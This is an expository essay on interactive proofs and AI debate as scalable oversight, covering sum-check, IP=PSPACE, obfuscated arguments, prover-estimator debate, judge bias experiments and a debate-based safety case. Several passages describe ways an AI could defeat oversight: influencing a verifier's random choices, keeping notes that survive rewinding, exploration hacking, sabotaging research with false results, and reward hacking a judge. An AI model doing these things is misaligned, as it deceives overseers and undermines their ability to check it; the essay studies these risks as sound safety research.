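In December 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a protocol for the permanent, which showed that even the hardest problems in co-NP have interactive proofs. Most theorists had thought that they had none and that interactive proofs reached little further than NP. The permanent of an N × N matrix is a weighted sum of N smaller permanents, so a prover who lies about the large one has to lie about at least one of the smaller ones. Checking every smaller permanent by breaking it down in the same way would produce about N! claims.

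Lund and colleagues avoid this by merging claims. Given claims about the permanents of two matrices C and D, the verifier asks the prover for the permanent of C + x(D − C) as a polynomial in x. It checks that the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1 match the claims about C and D, then picks a random x. Only the claim about the resulting matrix remains, and if either original claim was false, this one almost certainly is too. Eventually the verifier has a single claim about a 1 × 1 matrix, which it can check directly. For a 20 × 20 matrix of zeros and ones, a lying prover fools the verifier with probability below four in $10^{15}$. Since computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, every problem in co-NP has an interactive proof.

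Less than two weeks later, Adi Shamir extended the result to PSPACE, which includes the problem of deciding who wins a game in which two players take turns setting a formula's variables. In polynomial form, "for every x" becomes the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "for some x" becomes a + b − ab, where a and b are those two values. Each of these steps can double the degree, so after 50 of them the prover might have to send about $10^{15}$ coefficients. Shamir kept the degree low by adding dummy variables, so a prover can convince the verifier that a player wins without listing a reply to every sequence of moves.

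Interactive proofs can't go beyond PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can work through every possible conversation, one at a time, and calculate the best prover's chance of success. IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, is therefore exactly PSPACE.

Interactive proofs can verify "for all" claims that fixed certificates apparently can't. Suppose people have a quick, exact test for whether a design fails in a given situation. Then "this design has no flaw" means that the number of failing situations is 0, which a prover can establish with the sum-check protocol. "Some design has no flaw" is also in PSPACE, as is the question of whether a plan succeeds however other people respond, if the number of moves is limited.

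Leike's argument from complexity theory relies on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, but IP = PSPACE is a theorem, and its soundness holds against a prover of any ability. This matters when the prover may be much more capable than the people checking it. Most proof systems used in practice, including those in blockchains, rely on cryptographic assumptions instead. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) question whether relying on such assumptions is prudent for overseeing AI, since AI is putting them under increasing scrutiny. They cite a preprint from October 2026 that assumes the new 3-SAT algorithms are correct and derives a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, a problem that much of today's cryptography depends on.

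### More than one prover

A detective can learn more from two suspects in separate rooms than from one, because neither knows what the other has been asked. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that a polynomial-time verifier with two provers who can't communicate can check every problem in NEXP, whose certificates may be exponentially long (MIP = NEXP). If the provers share entangled quantum particles, the class of checkable problems grows to RE, which contains the halting problem (MIP* = RE).

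The theorem holds even if the provers agree on any strategy beforehand, as long as they cannot communicate once the questions begin. It therefore allows for the possibility that two copies of a model might coordinate by predicting each other's answers. For AI systems, the difficulty would be making sure that the provers cannot communicate during the test.

### What an honest prover can afford

IP = PSPACE allows even an honest prover unlimited computing power. For the formula with 100 variables, an honest prover following the protocol directly would begin by adding up $2^{99}$ terms for each value of the first variable. If an AI system couldn't do this, it couldn't prove a true claim, so the verifier would never accept anything, although it would still never be fooled.

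Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum therefore designed "doubly efficient" proofs, in which the honest prover also runs in polynomial time. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the costs. Picture a computation as a circuit with S gates and depth D, where the depth is the longest chain of gates that have to wait for one another. For an input of length n, the prover's time is polynomial in S, while the verifier's is roughly

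$$n + D \cdot (\log S)^{O(1)}.$$

If a circuit has a billion gates in a thousand layers, the verifier's work depends mainly on the number of layers. If every step depends on the one before, the number of layers D is about as large as the number of gates S, and the verifier saves no work.

These proofs let a weak computer confirm that a powerful one carried out a specified calculation correctly. A developer could use one to check that an AI system ran a billion safety tests and got the reported results, but the proof wouldn't cover situations left out of the tests. Interaction also makes it much easier to check a claim that a design has no flaw in any situation. But a polynomial-time prover can't in general establish such a claim, since running the prover and verifier together would then give a fast algorithm for some of the hardest problems in co-NP. The prover would need extra information,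 such as an argument that its developers or the design's author had already found.

### What the theorems assume

All of these results need an exact claim, an input the verifier can read or query, random choices the prover can't predict, and a verifier that makes no mistakes.

An interactive proof needs an exact claim, so it can't verify "this system is aligned" until someone has defined "aligned". Chen and colleagues assume that the verifier has a description of the computation it wants and lacks only the computing power to run it. They leave open whether any protocol could work when the verifier lacks even the description, as Wentworth's refrigerator buyer does.

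The sum-check protocol ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial g at a random point, so the verifier needs query access to g, as the lecture notes *The Sum-Check Protocol* state. Evaluating g is easy when it comes from a formula, but much harder if it includes a person's judgement about whether some behaviour is acceptable. The random point can give yes-or-no facts values such as 5 and 3, so the verifier would have to ask the person to judge a situation that cannot exist.

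Complexity theorists call a black box of this kind, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect, an oracle. Lund and colleagues pointed out that their theorem fails for some oracles. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan later proved that no efficient interactive proof can handle every computation that uses an oracle. As Chen and colleagues explain, if a result depends on each of a million judgements being right, the verifier has to check them all.

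It is just as important that the prover can't predict the verifier's choices. If the liar in the sum-check example had known that the verifier would choose x = 5, it could have sent $p_1(x) = 10x + 8$. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 5, which add up to 0 modulo 13, and its value at 5 is 6, which matches the true polynomial. The liar could then have answered the remaining questions honestly, and the verifier would have accepted the false claim. An AI system that could read or influence the verifier's random numbers could convince the verifier of almost anything.

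Software can meet the last requirement fairly well. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) even formalises the protocol in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. People do worse, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate how much their mistakes matter. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and a person performs the check correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, every bungled check passes, so the false claim gets through with probability at most

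$$1 - c(1-q).$$

In the graph game q is 1/2, so a perfect verifier needs seven rounds to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 1 per cent. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time needs eight. But each extra round also gives that person another chance to reject a true claim, and the guaranteed chance that a true claim passes all eight is only $0.9^8$, or 43 per cent. At 99 per cent reliability, seven rounds are enough, and the guaranteed chance that a true claim passes rises to 93 per cent.

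Zhang and colleagues also give the example of a conference schedule, where an organiser checks random requirements, such as whether a speaker is free. If one of 100 requirements is broken, the organiser needs 459 random checks to have a 99 per cent chance of finding it, while checking the whole list would take only 100. Random checking alone therefore isn't enough to make a weak checker powerful. The sum-check protocol works because it first puts the claim into a form in which one error affects almost every possible check.

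### Proofs from trained models

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff applied interactive proofs to learning in 2021. In their setting, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, a weak verifier wants a rule that fits some data about as well as the best rule in a given family. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) describes how the verifier gets help from a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The prover answers queries about the data, but the verifier arranges to know some of the answers already, as *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) explains.

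*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) uses a similar spot check for estimates of how training data influenced a model. The prover does most of the calculation, and the verifier repeats a small random part of it. For an error of ε, the verifier's computation falls from about $1/\varepsilon^3$ to about $1/\varepsilon^2$. If ε is 0.01, the verifier does a hundredth as much computation, ignoring constants and logarithms.

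PAC verification shows that a model is good on average, but a user still can't tell whether a particular answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains "self-proving" models, which give an answer and then prove it correct to a fixed verifier written by people. A model may fail to prove some answers, but the verifier's soundness holds for every input and every model.

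They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For 21 and 15, the model should answer 3 and supply the multipliers −2 and 3, because −2 × 21 + 3 × 15 = 3. The verifier checks this equation and that 3 divides both 21 and 15. The equation means that any number dividing both 21 and 15 also divides 3, so they have no larger common divisor. The same reasoning applies to other pairs, so no wrong answer can pass.

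| Training of a small transformer | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove an answer was much harder than learning to give it. Someone who accepted only proved answers from the second model would discard about 40 per cent of its output, nearly all of it correct. Adding intermediate steps to the training examples cut the discarded share to 4 per cent. The problem is also easy for the verifier, which asks no questions and receives a single message. The proof is therefore an ordinary NP certificate. The experiment shows that models can learn to supply such certificates, but it doesn't test what interaction adds. It also needed a separate model and a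 hand-written verifier for this one task. Amit and colleagues regard the now common practice of training language models on automatically checked rewards as an implementation of the reward method.

When nobody can write a verifier, researchers can try to train one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), by Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, studies systems in which both the prover and the verifier are neural networks. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls a prover checkable if some verifier always accepts its correct answers and no adversarial proof can make that verifier accept a wrong one. Training can make this more likely, but it only exposes the verifier to the misleading proofs that adversarial provers have found so far. The standard theorems guarantee soundness against every possible prover, but a trained verifier has no such guarantee unless someone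 proves it separately.

### Proofs that consult human judgement

Two papers from 2026 address the oracle problem. Chen and colleagues consider robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a result draws on a million human judgements and would survive changes to any 10 per cent of them. To get a false result accepted, a prover would have to misreport more than 100,000 judgements. If the verifier picks 44 judgements at random and puts those questions to a person, it has a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one lie. The rest of the protocol ensures that the prover can't change its reported judgements after seeing which ones the verifier picked, and that the result follows from them.

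Guan and colleagues reduce the resources this requires by rewinding the model, which developers can do to an AI system but not to a person. They save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model has no memory of the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it. One rewound model can thus largely replace several separated provers. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes anywhere that the verifier doesn't also rewind.

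In their experiment, the oracle was an image classifier that guessed a handwritten digit from six pixels, and the computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million such guesses. The verifier consulted the classifier only 74 to 80 times in the median run, whatever the number of votes, and accepted a false result with probability below one in a trillion. At the larger sizes, producing the proof took about 60 times as long as doing the calculation directly. Guan and colleagues point out that a majority vote doesn't need their protocol, since the verifier could estimate it by sampling about 80 guesses without a prover. They also picked images for which the vote was robust. The reduction in human judgement would matter more for computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers, which they have not yet tested.

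Robustness suits tasks where a few wrong judgements don't matter, such as deciding whether most of a long report is accurate. It doesn't suit the claim that a design has no flaw in any situation, because changing one judgement from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" makes that claim false. If people have to judge a million situations, the verifier still has to check nearly all of those judgements. The original form of debate, in which a second AI system argues the other side, doesn't require robustness, but it assumes that one of the two systems argues for the truth.

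## Debate between AI systems, and where the proof stops applying

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

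The proposal included an analogy to complexity theory in which the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm. Working alone, the judge can decide problems in P. If one AI system gives it an answer with a certificate, it can decide problems in NP. If two debaters with unlimited computing power play perfectly, it can decide every problem in PSPACE.

The proof is short, because a debate is the same kind of game as the one in which two players take turns setting a formula's variables. For any problem L in PSPACE, there is a quick test H such that

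$$q \in L \iff \exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Alice argues for "yes" and chooses the statements marked ∃, and Bob argues for "no" and chooses those marked ∀. Whoever is arguing for the true answer has a winning reply to anything the other says. The judge runs H once, at the end.

Debating the claim that a flawless design exists takes only two statements. Alice names a design, Bob names a situation in which he says it fails, and the judge checks whether it does. If the design has a flaw, a debater with unlimited computing power can easily find such a situation, but a real debater might never find it.

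### A debate about prime numbers

Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many prime numbers lie in a large range. In a smaller version, Alice claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

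| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's count for each half | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 11 and 7 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 51 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge divides it by 3, gets 17, and Bob wins. The judge did six additions and tested one number instead of 64. For the numbers up to $2^{100}$, 100 additions and one test would be enough. If Alice had given the correct count, 18, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

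In the sum-check protocol, a liar also has to defend a series of smaller false claims, but the verifier catches the lie using algebra and random numbers. In a debate, Bob exposes the lie, so the last step could instead be a person judging whether one clause of a contract is acceptable. Chen and colleagues explain that this drew alignment researchers to debate, because its PSPACE theorem still holds when the judge consults an oracle, while the single-prover theorem does not.

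The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that $\log_2 s + 3$ bits are enough to check the output of a circuit with s gates, or about 33 bits for a billion gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob gives the number of a gate she got wrong, and the judge looks up that gate and its inputs.

All these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only", and say that debate depends in practice on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In their one experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, which raised the classifier's six-pixel accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. This barely tested whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, because the agents could only choose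 which pixels to show, not lie about them.

### Errors that neither debater can find

In 2020 a team led by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tried debate with human debaters and judges. *Debate update*, their report on the work, describes many tricks that dishonest debaters found and the rule changes the team made to stop most of them. One trick was to use a vague term and decide later what it had meant. The remedy, called cross-examination, is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and question that copy later, without telling it how the debate has gone since.

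Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion against Bob with an argument of 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. Both know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is. Bob has to pick half of the argument to dispute, then half of that half, and so on. After ten blind choices, his chance of reaching the faulty step is 1 in 1,024. Otherwise the judge examines a correct step, and Alice wins.

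The judge can't reject a long argument whenever an opponent insists that it contains a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound one. If the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one wrong step, finding a randomly chosen step correct raises the probability that it is sound only from 50 per cent to 50.02 per cent.

For example, a computer can quickly show that 10,403 is not prime without finding its factors. Alice claims that it has no factor from 2 to 51 and none from 52 to 101. One of these claims must be false, since every number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root. Bob can find the false claim by trying the possible factors. But Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. No publicly known method can factor it. If Bob could always tell which half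 of the range contained a factor, he could find the factor in about 1,000 rounds of halving.

They doubt that this example would defeat debate, since an honest debater could explain why proving a number composite is so much easier than factoring it. They were more worried by the physics debates, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string, and saw no reliable way to tell these from honest arguments. Two honest arguments already had about 30 steps when less than half of each had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent steps are each 99 per cent certain, the chance that all of them are right is only 74 per cent.

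Part of the difficulty is that experts often know things for reasons they can't turn into an argument for a layperson. A physicist's experience may let her see the answer to a problem at once, but it doesn't help her find the bad step in someone else's 1,000-step derivation.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time computations, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is NP with a checker that may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. This limit removes most of what debate seemed to add to NP.

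### Writing out the whole argument

Suppose a careful person could work out the answer in T steps, some of which are human judgements. To avoid obfuscation, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires Alice to write down the result of every step. Bob then names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one.

If the human judgements are consistent, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs about $T \log T$ steps. The judge's time is proportional to $l \log T$, where $l$ is the length of one question to a person, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however large $T$ is. Alice can't hide an error from Bob, because he can work through the same steps himself and find where hers go wrong.

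For this to work, Bob has to predict accurately what a person would say about any step. The complete argument also has to exist in a form that people could check and be short enough to write out, which polynomial length doesn't guarantee. When the question calls for a solution, such as a plan, the theorem counts only the work of defending the solution and assumes that Alice already has one.

People do not always agree, so a second protocol replaces fixed judgements with probabilities. In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes a study because she estimates that three-quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

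Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that if every judgement's probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ. The honest debater then needs on the order of $K^2 T \log T$ steps, and the judge needs on the order of $K^2$ human judgements, with a large constant factor. Even for K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, although a version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean uses different constants.

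### Estimating where the error might be

Debate was attractive because two strong debaters could go straight to the step that matters, and writing out the whole argument loses that advantage. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restores it by giving one debater an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. After d rounds of splitting, a person judges what remains. Alice earns more when Bob's probability was further off, but only if she got the direction right.

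Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, and neither debater knows which one is false. Under the old rules Bob has to guess, and he loses nine times out of ten. Under the new rules he can say that exactly one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This gives every subclaim a probability of 0.9 while still implying that the whole claim is false. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, but Bob's probability is off by only 0.1, so she gains little. If she hides the next error in the same way, he will be off by at most 0.01.

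The main theorem compares what Alice can earn by being honest with what she can earn otherwise. Let p be the fraction of questions she answers correctly, and ρ a measure of how sensitive her argument is to errors in its parts.

- **Completeness:** if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument has sensitivity at most ρ on nearly all questions, she has a strategy whose expected reward on nearly all questions is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does.
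- **Soundness:** whatever Alice does, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to $p/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$, where η can be as small as we like if Bob does enough computation.

With ρ = 2 and d = 4, Alice earns at least 1/32, or about 0.031, if she is honest. If she is right on 80 per cent of questions, she earns at most 0.025 plus η. Training her to earn more therefore makes her more truthful, provided that η is well below the difference of 0.006.

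The computation Bob needs grows quickly with the number of subclaims, q. For questions of length n, his strategy takes about $q\,2^{3q} n d^2/\eta^2$ operations, each of which may involve running Alice's strategy once. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but it constructs that strategy by consulting the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find one some other way.

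The proof depends most on stability, the assumption that ρ is small. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. Overturning that majority would take about 50 reversals among the 200, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion requires all 300 steps of an argument to hold, ρ is 300.

A small ρ also means that training needs far fewer debates. If Alice always splits a claim into five true subclaims, any three of which would establish it, then ρ is 5/3. With six rounds, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal is on the order of $(5/3)^6$, or about 21. If Bob had to find a single hidden error by guessing under the old rules, he would need about $5^6$, or 15,625.

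Alice can lose when defending a true claim if the only available argument for it is unstable. In this sense the protocol is sound but incomplete, like a program checker that rejects any program it can't prove safe. Stability, like robustness, rules out showing that a design never fails by arguing one situation at a time.

An earlier preprint had an error in this theorem because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected theorem. The error appeared in the preprint even though mathematical results are among the easiest alignment research to check.

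### When the judge is wrong

In most of these theorems, a human judgement counts as correct by definition, but real judges make mistakes. People can limit the damage from random mistakes by repeating the debate or asking more judges. Neither helps with a mistake that every judge makes.

In the debate about primes, a judge who firmly believes that 51 is prime is right about 63 of the 64 numbers but can still be led to the wrong verdict. If Alice claims that there are 19 primes, she can win every time by making 51 the only number she counts wrongly. If she honestly says 18, Bob can win by disputing whichever half contains 51. Debate helps a good judge by narrowing the question to one decisive step, but the same narrowing lets a dishonest debater lead a biased judge to the step that the judge gets wrong. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results can extend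 to judges who answer some questions wrongly.

People have biases that debaters could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which manipulative rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

Model judges have biases too, and adding more of them may not help much. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that when several copies of a Qwen3 model voted on the same answers, their errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. At 0.95, nine votes carry about as much information as one independent vote. For MiniMax models the correlation was about 0.7, which makes nine votes equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

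We can measure the judge's errors where the right answer is known. But if the disputed step is whether some behaviour is acceptable, and nobody has defined "acceptable", the judge's error rate has no clear meaning.

### What the experiments have found

Most of the 2024 experiments gave the debaters information the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read a passage that was hidden from the judge. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and the judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive. But this may mainly show that debaters are good at finding relevant evidence, since the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too.

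In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer while the judge asks questions. Debate did better on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly chosen answer, but such a consultant is a weak rival because it often has to argue for something false. When the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

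In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed both the hidden information and the assigned sides. One model attempted a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed with the answer, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The table shows the gain over a consultant that defends its own answer.

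| Task | Debaters (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

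Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs of models are too few to establish this as a rule. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results, because it is about nine points in each of the first two rows, yet debate helped a lot in one and hardly at all in the other. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit.

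A wider gap can also make oversight harder. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that measured the gap in four games using Elo ratings, which are used to compare chess players. Debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given gap, but success fell in all of them as the overseen system grew stronger. These findings are compatible because a stronger critic can give the judge better objections, while a stronger opponent can make a false answer harder to refute. The code and logic experiments provide little evidence about the second effect, since no model in them had to defend an answer it disagreed with.

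Debate also has to keep working during training, which pushes models to exploit any weakness in the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy held up.

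Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained directly on the right answers. Debate therefore recovered 45 per cent of the gap between training without debate and training on the right answers, by the measure Leike uses for weak-to-strong generalisation. Weakening the judge further made it easier to fool, but an extra round of debate made up for that.

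These gains depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. A 150-word limit prevented that outcome, but a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a real flaw in a piece of research.

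The results with human judges are positive but modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, who chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, only somewhat better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while a single consultant produced no improvement. Initial accuracy was low partly because the experiment aimed for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken view of the topic. Groups that combined their answers in a weighted vote reached 65.3 per cent.

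With models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance. The best evidence that debate still works when debaters are trained to win therefore comes from model judges, since the strongest results with human judges used debaters without that training.

### A safety case with blank boxes

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take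 a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre.

The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because developers keep training the agent through debate.
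4. The remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

If the agent takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 1 per cent, the fourth claim requires the developer to assume that all 100 errors could be part of one coordinated plan, and to show that even such a plan would not cause unacceptable harm. The argument therefore doesn't cover settings in which a few mistakes could be catastrophic.

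Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines. For the first claim, developers would have to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. Nobody knows a robust way to do this. There is also only weak evidence that ordinary training methods would find the best strategies in a reasonable time.

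The second claim needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate had not been published when the sketch was written, and its theorem now supplies part of the missing proof. But the theorem assumes stability, and the sketch leaves the box for evidence of stability blank. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure. They also worry that some truths, such as which research idea is promising, may not have a step-by-step argument. A false claim might have a convincing argument if the prover uses a word in different senses in different subclaims, since the judge sees only the last subclaim.

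The sketch covers empirical and conceptual questions about AI research but excludes value judgements, so even a completed version would not establish what an AI system ought to value.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to how alignment researchers use safety cases in general. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Alignment researchers have tended to use one to justify a system that already exists. If they followed the established practice, developers would start working on the blank boxes before training the agent, and could change its design based on what they found.

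## What AI achieves when a machine can check the answer

Researchers developed debate for questions that no machine can settle, but AI has made some of its fastest progress on tasks where a machine can check the answer. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei attributes this progress to how easy the answers are to check. Under his "verifier's law", the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to check. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check.

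The law is about training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions, a checker scores them, and training makes the kinds that scored well more likely. The model therefore learns to find good solutions from the checker's scores, whereas in the definition of NP, V is only used to recognise them. P ≠ NP concerns only worst cases, so it would not contradict Wei.

Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

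1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks how good the solution really is.
5. It is easy to rank several solutions to the same problem.

One problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score well, has worked on it. By contrast, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

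Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check, and AI has solved most of them. But benchmarks that are hard to score rarely become popular, as Wei also observes, so this record gives little evidence about how AI does on tasks that are hard to check. It is much stronger evidence that easy checking helps than that progress is proportional to how easy a task is to check. Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance.

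### Four thousand problems

The strongest evidence for Wei's prediction comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Alex Chen reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) that the collection has 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. That is roughly one family for every 11 problems attempted.

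Finding these results took little compute. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. If every attempt had produced a plausible paper, referees would have had to reject about ten for each one worth keeping. A proof checker can do that using almost no human time, but only around 45 per cent of the papers came with any Lean code.

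Three papers without Lean code were retracted because of a sign error. Aaronson finds it reassuring that no AI result with a Lean certificate has needed retracting. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if Lean made no difference, three faulty papers would all fall among the 55 per cent without it about one time in six, and more often if a single error lay behind all three. The way Lean checks proofs is a better reason to trust the certified results.

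Understanding the results was much harder than finding them. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than known methods do. That proof had a Lean certificate, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

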